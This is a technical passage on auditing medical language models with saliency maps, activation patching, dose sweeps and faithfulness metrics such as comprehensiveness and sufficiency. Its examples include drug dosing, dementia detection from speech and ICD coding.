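Marinescu and colleagues combined the saliency scores with their other tests to map the 80 layers of Llama3.3-70B. They located diseases in layers 0 to 5 and possibly 27 to 37, drugs in layers 15 to 45, and doses somewhere in layers 0 to 40. They describe the dose result as more inconclusive than the others, and its range covers half the model, so it does little to narrow the search. In GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-32B, most of the tests pointed to the second half of the model instead. A developer therefore cannot assume that the layers found in one model are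 the right ones to retrain in another.

The atorvastatin prompt also shows a difficulty with drug questions, because rosuvastatin, another statin, would suit this patient just as well. If the attribution target is the lead of "Atorvastatin" over "Rosuvastatin", the map may show only why the model ranks one familiar name above another. To learn why it answered with a statin at all, an auditor could pool the names of several statins and contrast them with those of other cholesterol drugs, such as ezetimibe.

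Marinescu and colleagues measured how well Llama3.3-70B's internal vectors for drugs separated into groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the best layer, grouping by medical specialty scored 0.19 and by mechanism of action 0.07. Both scores are low, so neither grouping separates the drugs well. The model may still treat two heart drugs as similar even when they work in different ways, which would make the choice of a rival drug matter more.

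### "Alive or dead" as a test of dose safety

Whether a patient would survive a dose is a poor measure of whether the dose is safe. The usual dose of amlodipine for high blood pressure is 5 mg a day and the maximum is 10 mg. A patient who took 20 mg would very probably survive, so "alive" would be the right answer even though the dose was unsafe. An overdose of 100 mg can kill, although patients have survived such overdoses with treatment. Asking about survival also misses doses that are too small to work. A saliency map for "alive" against "dead" would therefore show which words drive a prediction about survival, which is rarely what a pharmacist checking a prescription needs.

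To locate the layers that handle doses, Marinescu and colleagues used activation patching with the words "stable" and "dead". The clean prompt described a patient who took 5 mg of amlodipine, with "stable" as the expected answer. The corrupted prompt changed the dose to 100 mg and the expected answer to "dead". They ran the model on the 100 mg prompt, replaced one layer's attention and feed-forward outputs with those from the 5 mg run, and computed

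$$P = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{100}}{D_{5} - D_{100}}$$

where $D$ is the logit of "stable" minus the logit of "dead". A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the preference from the 5 mg prompt. Scores typically fall between 0 and 1.

Most of the reported scores do not. At the best layer, the average was 0.92 in Gemma3-27B, 1.71 in MedGemma-27B, 2.64 in Llama3.3-70B, 4.23 ± 11.04 in GPT-OSS-120B and 7.33 ± 12.29 in Qwen-32B. It was 21.25 ± 46.75 in ClinicalCamel-70B, one of six other medical and life science models in the study.

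The most likely cause is a denominator close to zero. Suppose changing the dose from 100 mg to 5 mg raises $D$ by 4.0 on one prompt and by only 0.1 on another, and the patch raises it by 2.0 and 1.4:

| Prompt | Effect of the dose | Effect of the patch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.4 | 14 |

The average score is 7.25, almost all of it from prompt B, where the denominator is small because the model hardly distinguishes 5 mg from 100 mg. Dividing the total effect of the patches by the total effect of the doses gives 3.4 / 4.1, or 0.83, a much more sensible result. If small denominators also explain the 7.33 for Qwen-32B, that score reflects the model's weak response to some doses more than where it handles them.

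The way a model splits numbers into tokens could add to the problem. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so "100" takes three positions and "5" only one. If a patch copies vectors position by position between prompts with these doses, every token after the dose is misaligned. Using two doses with the same number of tokens, such as 5 mg and 9 mg or 10 mg and 90 mg, avoids this.

An auditor who uses patching on doses should report the numerator and denominator of the patching score separately, and leave out prompts where the dose barely changes the model's preference. Tan and colleagues applied a similar rule when they kept only logit differences above 1. The dose results for Llama3.3-70B also need this kind of check, because the highest patching score was at the last layer, 79, while dose knowledge is in the first half of the model on the combined map.

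### Brand names and generic names

A drug's brand and generic names affect a map differently depending on whether they appear in the answer or the prompt. When they appear in the answer, the auditor has to decide whether to pool them. The counts in *Curbside Chatbots* suggest that this decision matters much more for some drugs than for others. Among responses that named the drug, the table shows the share that used only the brand name.

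| Drug and brand | Responses to clinicians | Responses to people asking for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 7.8% | 33.0% |

A target that counts only "lisdexamfetamine" would miss a third of the recommendations to patients. A target that counts only "sertraline" would miss very few whole responses, but it could still fail at the decision token because the brand name may sometimes come first. "Zoloft" appeared in 35.3 percent of the responses to people asking for themselves, usually together with the generic name. Computing the probability of both names on the prompt in question is safer than relying on these averages.

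Two names for the same drug in a prompt should lead to the same answer. Gallifant and colleagues built the RABBITS dataset in 2024 to test this. According to *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (2024), the dataset contains 3,680 expert-verified pairs of product names and ATC codes, which classify drugs by the organ they act on and by their chemistry. The coding paper reuses the pairs for a different task, having a model find the right code for a product name. It adds 5,744 names from Health Canada and 200 real prescription notes, one of which reads "microlax miroenema", with the second word misspelled.

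The same kind of swap can check a word map. Suppose a model accepts 5 mg of amlodipine as a normal dose, and the map gives "amlodipine" a high score. The auditor replaces the name with the brand name, "Norvasc", and reruns the model. If the answer changes, the model's response to the dose depends on which name appears, and the map for "amlodipine" doesn't apply to prescriptions that use the brand name. The map alone can't show this, because it describes only how the model responds to small changes in the vectors for the name in the prompt.

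The two names may also have different numbers of tokens, so the auditor should compare their total signed scores. The misspelled note shows another reason to compare totals, since a typing error can break a word into different fragments, and the highest score may move from one fragment to another while the model's answer stays the same.

### Split numerals and units

Different tokenizers split the same dose in different places. Llama-3 models group digits from the left, three at a time, so "1500" becomes "150" and "0". A heat map that highlights only "150" would suggest a dose ten times too small. Summing the signed scores over the whole number, and usually over the unit as well, avoids this mistake.

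Deleting a single token from a number can change the dose instead of removing it. In "12.5 mg", removing the decimal point produces "125 mg", and removing the "1" produces "2.5 mg". The test then measures the effect of changing the prescription. To find out how the model answers without a dose, the auditor has to remove the number and its unit, or replace both with a phrase such as "an unspecified dose".

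Units matter as much as numbers. A common daily dose of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, is 100 micrograms, and 100 mg would be a thousand times as much. The unit comes after the number, which affects where a quantity's influence appears in a map. The position of "100" cannot attend to the "mg" that follows it, so the model cannot combine the two until it reaches the unit. From the middle layers onward, the unit's position may therefore carry information about the whole quantity. This may partly explain why "Hg", the end of "72 mm Hg", scored highly for the diabetes patient, although after a single layer the model has had little chance to combine the number with its unit.

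Marinescu and colleagues gave Llama3.3-70B 50 prompts with potassium chloride doses from 1,500 mg, the recommended dose in their study, to 20,000 mg, which they describe as deadly. Early in the model, the vectors formed two groups that did not match the answers "alive" and "dead", and the researchers say they do not understand why. The groups may reflect how the model splits numbers into tokens. If the prompts gave the doses without commas, four-digit doses would end in a one-digit token ("150" and "0") and five-digit doses in a two-digit token ("200" and "00"). Writing the same doses in grams would test this explanation.

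A model may also respond to the size of a number without using what the number refers to. For example, in the diabetes study, Liu and colleagues raised the stated cost ratio from 2 to 20, once for missed cases and once for false alarms. They tested three wordings, including "A missed diagnosis is [X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert." The log-odds of HIGH should rise as missed cases become more serious and fall as false alarms do.

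| Model and wording | Missed cases cost more (should rise) | False alarms cost more (should fall) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | +0.713 | −0.244 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, "X-fold" | −0.142 | −0.217 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, original | +0.459 | −0.672 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, "X-fold" | −1.450 | +0.083 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | +0.268 | +0.272 |

Of the 12 combinations of model and wording, only the two larger models with the original wording moved in the correct direction in both situations. Qwen-2.5-7B moved towards HIGH by almost the same amount whichever error the number described. A map of its prompt could give "20" a positive score in both situations, and an auditor who saw only the map for the situation where a missed case was the worse error would wrongly conclude that the model had understood how serious a missed case was. An auditor could make the same mistake with doses, because a model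 that answers "unsafe" whenever the prompt contains a large number will often be right.

### Why the slope at 5 mg does not predict the answer at 100 mg

Suppose the target $F$ is the lead of "safe" over "unsafe" for 5 mg of amlodipine, and both "5" and "100" are single tokens. A gradient offers a linear estimate of the target after the swap:

$$F(100) \approx F(5) + (x_{100} - x_5) \cdot g_5$$

Here $x_5$ and $x_{100}$ are the two token vectors and $g_5$ is the gradient at "5". In an example with two numbers per vector, $x_5$ is (0.4, 0.1), $x_{100}$ is (−0.2, 0.5) and $g_5$ is (1, −2). Gradient times input gives "5" a score of 0.2. The estimated effect of replacing "5" with "100" is −1.2 − 0.2 = −1.4, which is seven times as large and has the opposite sign. The score on the map therefore isn't an estimate of how another dose would change the model's output.

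The estimated change of −1.4 may be just as misleading. If $F$ is 3.0 at 5 mg, the estimate for 100 mg is 1.6, which still means "safe", but running the model at 100 mg might give −2.0. The slope describes tiny steps from the vector for "5", while "100" has a separate vector that the model learned from different text. Replacing one with the other doesn't take the model through the doses in between.

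Dose limits also make the response uneven. A model that has learned the maximum dose of amlodipine should give similar answers at 2.5, 5 and 10 mg, and a different answer just above 10 mg. Its slope at 5 mg could be near zero, as in the saturation example, even though the answer depends on the dose. Marinescu and colleagues found a similar jump in how Llama3.3-70B represents age. At layer 37, the vectors changed abruptly between ages 17 and 18, which a slope measured at 16 would barely reflect. The change probably occurs because the model separates teenagers from adults.

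The effect of a number also depends on the drug. A dose of 100 mg is normal for sertraline and dangerous for amlodipine, so no single score can capture how "100" affects safety. Integrated gradients can account exactly for the difference in the model's output between two doses if the auditor uses the 100 mg prompt as the baseline for the 5 mg prompt. But the number receives the entire difference because nothing else in the prompt changes. Comparing the outputs of two forward passes gives the same result with far less computation.

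### Pairing a map with a dose sweep

A dose sweep runs the same prompt with a series of doses and records the target each time. It shows where the model's answer changes, while a map shows which other words affect the answer at a given dose. An auditor could combine them as follows:

1. Write a prompt with one clear criterion. For example, an adult with high blood pressure and a healthy liver takes 5 mg of amlodipine by mouth once a day. Is this within the recommended range, yes or no?
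2. Use the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" as the target, with pooled spellings, and check that these words hold nearly all the probability.
3. Choose the doses and look up the correct answers before running the model. Include doses just below and just above the limit.
4. Run every dose and plot the target.
5. Make maps at the usual dose and on both sides of the point where the answer changes. Add up the scores for the number and its unit.
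6. Repeat the sweep with controls that should leave the curve unchanged, and with others that should reverse or move it.

The following results are invented to show how to read the two together.

| Dose | Correct answer | Lead of "Yes" | Score for the dose on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg | Yes | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 mg | Yes | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 mg | Yes | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| 20 mg | No | 1.1 | −1.6 |
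| 50 mg | No | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| 100 mg | No | −2.0 | −0.2 |

The sweep shows a fall of 5.0 between 5 mg and 100 mg, but the map at 5 mg gives the dose a score of only 0.1, so an auditor who saw only that map could think that the dose doesn't affect the answer. The sweep also shows that at 20 mg, twice the maximum, the model still gives "Yes" a probability of about 75 percent, an error that no single map would show. Once the auditor has found this error, a map at 20 mg could show which words keep the model at "Yes", such as "once a day" or "healthy liver", and the auditor could change those words to test their effect.

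Writing the same dose as "5mg", "5.0 mg" or "5,000 micrograms", or replacing "amlodipine" with "Norvasc", should leave the curve nearly unchanged. If the answers differ, the model is responding to the form of the text. Replacing amlodipine with sertraline should move the curve, because sertraline has a much higher normal dose range. If the model rates 100 mg as equally unsafe for both drugs, it may be judging the number alone.

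Reversing the question to ask whether the dose exceeds the recommended maximum tests for the failure that Liu and colleagues found with costs. Large doses should now raise "Yes". If they lower "Yes" in both versions, the model probably associates large numbers with "No" whatever the question. Another control keeps the dose at 5 mg and varies an irrelevant number, such as the patient's room number. The procedure needs perhaps 50 forward passes and a few backward passes, about as much computation as one integrated-gradients map.

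Sweeping the glucose value would also help explain the change at "148" in the diabetes prompt. The auditor would vary the value from about 100 to 220 mg/dL, with extra points around 140 and 200, where the usual diagnostic categories change. Running each value with and without the sentence about equal costs gives two curves of log-odds. If the gap between them is constant, the sentence only moved the threshold. If the gap widens as glucose rises, the sentence weakened the effect of the reading, as the map suggests.

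## Testing whether the highlighted words affect the answer

A dose sweep tests one number in the prompt. To test a whole word map, an auditor can remove the words with the highest scores, run the model again and record how far the target falls. If the map is faithful, removing these words should lower the target much more than removing the same number of randomly chosen words.

### Removing the top words, or keeping only them

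The two standard tests are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, compute comprehensiveness as follows:

1. Rank the words from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Remove the top word, run the model and record the drop in the target.
3. Remove the next word as well, and continue until none are left.
4. Average the drops over all the steps.

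$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(F(x) - F(x \setminus r_{1:k})\Big)$$

Here $F$ is the target, $x$ is the prompt, $N$ is the number of words, and $r_{1:k}$ are the $k$ highest-ranked words. Researchers call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), and higher values are better.

Sufficiency measures whether the top words are enough to preserve the answer. The calculation is the same, except that it removes words from the bottom of the ranking first, so the top words stay longest. A low value is good, because the target should hardly change while the important words remain. Many studies save computation by testing only a few fractions, such as the top 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens.

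In an invented case, "Pneumonia" scores 2.0 higher than "Bronchitis". "Crackles" accounts for 1.2 of this difference, "fever" for 0.6, "cough" for 0.2 and "exam" for none. The map correctly ranks "crackles" first and "fever" second, but it wrongly places "exam" above "cough".

| Words removed | Drop, top words first | Drop, bottom words first | Average drop, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
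| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

The map has a comprehensiveness of 1.7 and a sufficiency of 0.8, while a random ranking averages 1.25 on both. Without this comparison, 1.7 would seem stronger than it is. A single prompt is also weak evidence, because two of the 24 possible orders of four words have a comprehensiveness of at least 1.7, so a random ranking would do as well as the map one time in twelve. The auditor should therefore average over many prompts.

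A deletion curve plots the target after each word is removed. An insertion curve starts with all the words removed and plots the target as they are restored, starting with the highest-ranked. The two curves give the same information in this example because each word adds a fixed amount. They can disagree in a real model, where a word's effect depends on which other words are present.

### Scores that do not compare across models

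Even a perfect map can get a poor score. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models that each take four inputs, all equal to 1. The input weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. The correct ranking of the inputs is known for both models, but its comprehensiveness is 0.75 in the first and 0.90 in the second, only because the second relies on fewer inputs.

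The highest possible comprehensiveness score also depends on how a model combines its inputs. It was 0.6 in a toy model where either of two inputs was enough, and 0.925 in one that needed both. Edin and colleagues found that the upper limit averaged 0.3 for one trained language model and 0.8 for another on the same dataset, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. They found eleven published studies that had compared such scores across models.

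Their correction rescales each score between the lowest and highest values that any ranking could reach:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

In the pneumonia example, the limits are 0.75 and 1.75, so the map scores 0.95 and a random ranking scores 0.5. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the words, which is easy for four words, but twelve words have about 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues search only the most promising orders. A hospital needs this kind of correction to compare how faithful two models' maps are. The correction matters less for choosing between two map-making methods on the same model and prompts.

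### The problem of unnatural text

Deleting "crackles" from the pneumonia prompt leaves "and chest on exam", which no clinician would write. Little training text looks like this, so the target may fall because the wording is ungrammatical, even if the finding had little effect. The model might also infer the missing word from the surrounding words and give the same answer, which would make an important word look irrelevant.

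The random control partly addresses this objection, because random deletions break sentences too. But they often remove words such as "a" and "has", whose loss hardly changes the meaning. A stricter control removes random words of the same kind as the highlighted ones, such as other symptoms, with the same number of tokens.

Auditors can also repeat the test with different replacements for the removed words, because a result that holds across several replacements is less likely to be caused by one of them. Edin and colleagues replaced each removed word with a mask token. GPT-2 has no mask token, so they used its end-of-text token, which may lead the model to treat the document as finished. *Jacobian Scopes* replaces the token vectors with zeros and then repeats the test with padding tokens.

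Another response, proposed by Hase and colleagues in 2021, is for developers to train the model on partly masked text so that gaps are no longer unusual. This is practical for a small classifier, but few auditors can retrain a large language model, and the retrained model would not be the one that gave the original answer.

### Substituting one finding for another

The remaining option is to write text that a clinician would accept. Instead of deleting "crackles", the auditor replaces "chest crackles on exam" with "clear lungs on exam" and records

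$$\Delta_i = F(x) - F(x_{i \to s})$$

where $x_{i \to s}$ is the prompt with finding $i$ replaced by $s$. Doing this for every finding gives a list of measured effects, and the auditor can check whether the map ranks the findings in the same order. Two controls help. Replacing "crackles" with "rales", an older word for the same sound, should change little, and so should replacing a finding with a low score.

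Replacing a word measures something slightly different from deleting it. Clear lungs are evidence against pneumonia, whereas a prompt that doesn't mention the lungs gives no evidence about them either way. If deleting "crackles" lowers the lead by 1.2 and replacing it with "clear lungs" lowers it by 2.5, both numbers can be right. The replacement must also fit the rest of the case. Changing "man" to "woman" in a prompt about an enlarged prostate describes an impossible patient, which makes the test no better than a deletion.

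Substitution takes clinicians' time, and the result depends on which replacement they choose. The method suits a short list of findings in a few dozen prompts better than a benchmark with thousands of texts.

### Soft perturbation and the number of words kept

Zhao and Shan proposed a gentler automatic test in 2024. It scales each word's score from 0 to 1 and treats the result as the probability of keeping the word. A word with a score of 0.9 keeps its vector in about nine runs out of ten and has it set to zero in the rest. The test therefore uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

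The metrics then measure how far the model's whole output distribution moves, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \big(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\big)^2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If $H_0$ is the distance when every vector is zero, the two metrics are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

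$H_{\text{keep}}$ is the distance when high-scoring words tend to be kept, and $H_{\text{remove}}$ is the distance when they tend to be removed. Soft-NS is a version of sufficiency, Soft-NC is a version of comprehensiveness, and high values are good for both. If $H_0$ is 0.8 and $H_{\text{keep}}$ is 0.2, Soft-NS is 0.75. Because the distance covers the whole vocabulary, a word such as "diagnosis" can count as important here, although it would not with a contrastive target.

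Huang and Chan found a flaw in these metrics. A method that gives high scores to most words keeps most of the text, so the output barely changes and Soft-NS rises even if the scores are poor. They tested this on film reviews with a Llama model. Integrated gradients kept 18 tokens on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.089. Random scores kept 80 tokens and had a higher Soft-NS of 0.132, which shows that the metric is measuring something other than faithfulness. The only method that beat random scores was Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 tokens and had a Soft-NS of 0.138.

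Their corrected versions, π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS, make every method keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. They raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $s_i$ the score of token $i$. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 keep one word out of four on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which keep 1.6 words, or 40 percent. The ranking stays the same. For π-Soft-NC, the matched share is the share of words that the test removes. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

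Huang and Chan acknowledge that, even with the correction, a prompt with some vectors set to zero may still differ from anything the model would normally receive. They also run a variant that holds attention fixed at its values for the original prompt. This stops the model from shifting its attention when words are removed, so the result depends mainly on the information those words carried.

### What current comparisons have found

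Huang and Chan used the corrected metrics to compare eight methods against random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The five datasets covered film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage, questions about stories, and biographies. Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC on both models, but no method was clearly best on π-Soft-NS.

In one of the two models, the gradient methods did no better than random scores on average π-Soft-NC. Plain gradients scored 0.490, gradient times input 0.493, and both integrated gradients and random scores 0.499. The best method reached 0.520. In the other model, Grad-ELLM had a clearer lead, with 0.919 against 0.887 for the runner-up, but this lead came from the yes-or-no questions, where scores rose above 2. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and raw attention 0.57. The gradient methods did beat random scores on average π-Soft-NS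 in both models. However, Huang and Chan report that methods had an advantage over random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5, which is when the test kept or removed more than half of the words.

*Jacobian Scopes* reports much larger gaps between gradient methods and chance. Its experiment zeroed the top 5, 10 and 20 percent of token vectors and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell, across 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA, the task is to predict the last word of a passage. The other dataset contains German text with English translations. The table shows three of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and larger numbers mean a bigger fall.

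| Method | Llama-3.2 3B, last word | Qwen2.5 3B, last word | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| Gradient times input | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.55 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.20 |

The best of the three Scopes beat the best older method by a statistically significant margin in 10 of the 12 combinations. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients won the translation test on Gemma-3 4B. Many of the Scopes' wins are small, such as 1.17 against 1.12 in the first column. Which method an auditor chooses therefore often matters less than whether they use one at all, although integrated gradients did much worse than the rest on Llama.

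A method may also do well on this test for a reason unrelated to meaning. Language models often direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a prompt, whatever those tokens are, and *Jacobian Scopes* notes that this can raise the scores of early tokens. Setting these tokens to zero could badly disrupt the model, so a method that ranks them high would do well on the test even though they carry no evidence for the answer.

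*Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* (Datta, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2025 workshop) reported that integrated gradients reliably captured how much each worked example in a prompt influenced the model's prediction. Later examples generally received higher scores, which agreed with results from methods that don't use gradients. Scoring a whole example is easier than scoring a word, because errors on individual tokens can cancel out.

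Attribution seems to be harder in long prompts. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up password in unrelated text, asked for it at the end, and checked that the model answered correctly. They then measured what share of the total score fell on the instructions, the sentence with the password and the question. Even in the shortest prompts, more than half fell on the unrelated text, and at 10,000 tokens that share could exceed 90 percent. Much of it landed on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

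This decline is partly arithmetic. A gradient norm is almost never exactly zero, so the tiny scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens can add up to more than the large scores of a few relevant ones. The top of the ranking may still be correct, so an auditor reading a heat map of a long discharge summary should look at the highest-scoring words and ignore the general shading.

### Dementia detection from speech

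All of these comparisons used general text, and good results on film reviews don't guarantee good results on clinical notes. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, ran deletion and insertion tests on a clinical task. Their models read transcripts of people describing a picture of a child stealing cookies and predicted whether the speaker had dementia. The test set had 48 transcripts, half from people with dementia.

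They compared three versions of BERT, a small language model. The main one, DAPF, receives the transcript followed by an unfinished sentence about the diagnosis and fills in a word such as "healthy" or "dementia", much as a generative model answers at the decision token. The other two use an ordinary classification layer, one with the unfinished sentence and one without. DAPF was 83 percent accurate, and the other two were each 81 percent accurate.

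The researchers trained each model five times from different random seeds and averaged each word's integrated-gradients scores over the five runs to guard against patterns that appear in only one run. In DAPF, "reach", "out" and "something" counted most towards dementia, and "okay" counted most against it. Some averages varied widely between seeds. "Cookies" had a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.19, so whether it appeared to favor dementia could depend on the training run.

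They then masked the words with the highest positive scores, or restored them, and measured the change in the predicted probability of dementia. The table gives the changes in percentage points. Positive numbers mean that the words supported the prediction, which is consistent with the map.

| Model | Test | Top 5% of words | Top 20% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPF | Deletion | 0.8 | 0.6 | −3.2 |
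| DAPF | Insertion | −1.9 | −3.5 | −9.2 |
| Classifier, transcript only | Deletion | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Classifier, transcript only | Insertion | 3.7 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| Classifier with added sentence | Deletion | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Classifier with added sentence | Insertion | 2.8 | 7.9 | 12.3 |

The maps for DAPF fail the insertion test, because restoring the words that supposedly point to dementia makes the model less likely to predict it. The two classifiers do better on insertion, but their deletion effects are small. Masking the top 5 percent had an effect of 2.6 points on the transcript-only classifier, with a standard deviation of 2.9 across seeds.

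The study reports no random ranking for comparison, so these numbers don't show whether masking the selected words changes the prediction more than masking a random 5 percent of the words would. The study's definition of insertion also seems inconsistent with its results. As defined, the insertion test starts with the selected words masked and then restores them, which should exactly reverse the deletion and give the same number. The reported numbers differ, so the test probably started with other words masked as well.

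A second attribution method also casts doubt on DAPF's word scores. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde applied a method based on Shapley values to one of the five runs and compared its scores with those from integrated gradients for 20 words that integrated gradients had ranked high or low. Only 11 of the words' scores had the same sign under both methods, barely more than chance. "Cookies" counted towards dementia under one method and against it under the other. The researchers suggest testing clinically meaningful changes to the transcripts in future work, which would be a form of substitution.

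### Medical coding

Hospitals assign standard codes to each patient's diagnoses and procedures, and models can suggest these codes from the discharge summary. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, note that most research on explaining these suggestions has relied on attention. An exception is a 2024 study led by Edin, which also assessed methods based on gradients and on removing words. It introduced AttInGrad, which multiplies a word's attention by its gradient-times-input score.

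Li, Schlegel and colleagues ran removal and keep-only tests on three coding models, using the words with the most attention. They measured the effect as a relative fall in precision, the share of the model's top suggestions that were correct:

$$\frac{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{changed}}}{S_{\text{original}}}$$

Scoring a map by how much precision falls when the highlighted words are removed mixes faithfulness with accuracy. For example, a model might wrongly assign the pneumonia code to a summary that says "pneumonia ruled out" because of the word "pneumonia". A faithful map highlights that word, but removing it corrects the error, so precision rises and the map gets a negative score. Measuring the fall in the probability of the suggested code, whether or not the code is correct, avoids this problem.

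The data can cause a similar problem. Li, Schlegel and colleagues report that MDACE, the main earlier dataset with marked evidence for each code, has labels that differ greatly from those usually used to train coding models. One model's precision fell from 78 percent on the standard labels to 55 percent on MDACE. Tests that depend on correct answers may therefore reflect the mismatch in labels. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), another analysis of MDACE, lists a formal definition of sufficient and complete evidence among the field's open problems. Evidence that justifies a code to a human coder may not be enough for the model to produce that code, and faithfulness concerns only whether the evidence is enough for the model.

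### When ChatGPT judges the highlighted words

In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) studied a model that classifies Alzheimer's disease from written summaries of test results and patient details. They combined six attribution methods into one map, with and without a sparse autoencoder. They scored the maps on sparseness, which is high when a few tokens hold most of the attribution, and on stability, which is high when a small change in the input or output hardly changes the map.

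A map can be sparse and stable without showing which words affect the model's answer. For example, a map that always highlights the first token would be perfectly sparse and stable. The training objective for the combined maps also included both properties, so good results on them are partly due to training.

To assess clinical relevance, Mamalakis and colleagues gave ChatGPT the top 50 percent of tokens from each map. In the two-class tasks, ChatGPT identified the Alzheimer's group from all the maps. It found task artifacts, such as instruction counts, in the maps made without the autoencoder, and coherent signs of cognitive decline in those made with it. In the three-class task, it failed to identify the disease from the maps made without the autoencoder. They conclude that the autoencoder makes the explanations more reliable and diagnostically valid.

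The test measures how easily another model can make medical sense of the selected words, which is close to plausibility and can work against faithfulness. If the classifier relied on instruction counts, a faithful map would highlight them, and ChatGPT would rate that map as worse. The set-up also made the task easier, because half of the tokens in a patient summary usually contain plenty of evidence, each file covered patients from a single class, and its first column held the full text. Mamalakis and colleagues describe the result as a comparison of how interpretable the maps are.

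A sufficiency test would give the same highlighted tokens back to the classifier and check whether its prediction changed. Giving ChatGPT a random half of the tokens would show how much of its success depended on which tokens the saliency map highlighted.

### Randomizing the model's weights

Deletion tests change the prompt, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) changed the model. It replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and made a new map after each step. A map that stays the same cannot be explaining what the model learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should, but guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp outlines of objects, hardly changed when the higher layers were randomized.

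For text, the check is most relevant to methods that multiply by the input. Suppose the vector for "crackles" is three times as long as the vector for "exam". If random weights produce gradients of similar size for both words, the gradient-times-input score for "crackles" will still tend to be about three times as large, even though random weights contain no information about lungs. Popescu and colleagues cite a study by Kokhlikyan and colleagues, which found that multiplying by the input preserved patterns in the text across different models and made the models' explanations look alike.

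Many researchers adopted the check, but others have questioned what it proves. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the original results came from the choice of images and tasks more than from the saliency methods. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that randomizing a model from the top layer down leaves the lower layers' activations intact. Strong activations there are likely to keep influencing the output, so even a good map should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps can score very well, because noise never resembles the original map.

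The check can therefore show that a method is bad, but not that it is good. An auditor can run it with little computation by making the same map with a randomly initialized copy of the model and computing the rank correlation between the two sets of word scores. If "crackles" and "fever" score highest in both maps, their high scores in the original are not evidence that the model learned to use them.

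## What a word score cannot show

Even a map that passes these tests gives each word a single number, and one number cannot describe how words work together.

### Two findings that are each enough

Suppose that fever and crackles each provide enough evidence for "Pneumonia" on their own. Let $a$ be the evidence from "fever" and $b$ the evidence from "crackles", and let the output be

$$f = \min(1,\, a + b)$$

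with $a = b = 1$. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network of this kind to show how gradients and single deletions can both miss evidence. Four calculations on the same function give four results:

| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 for each finding | Would slightly weaker evidence change the output? |
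| Deleting one finding | 0 for each finding | Does the output need this finding when the other is present? |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 for each finding | How much of the rise from the baseline does each finding receive? |
| Deleting both findings | 1 for the pair | Does the output depend on the two findings together? |

The gradient is zero because the output is saturated. Integrated gradients gets around this and splits the total equally between the two findings.

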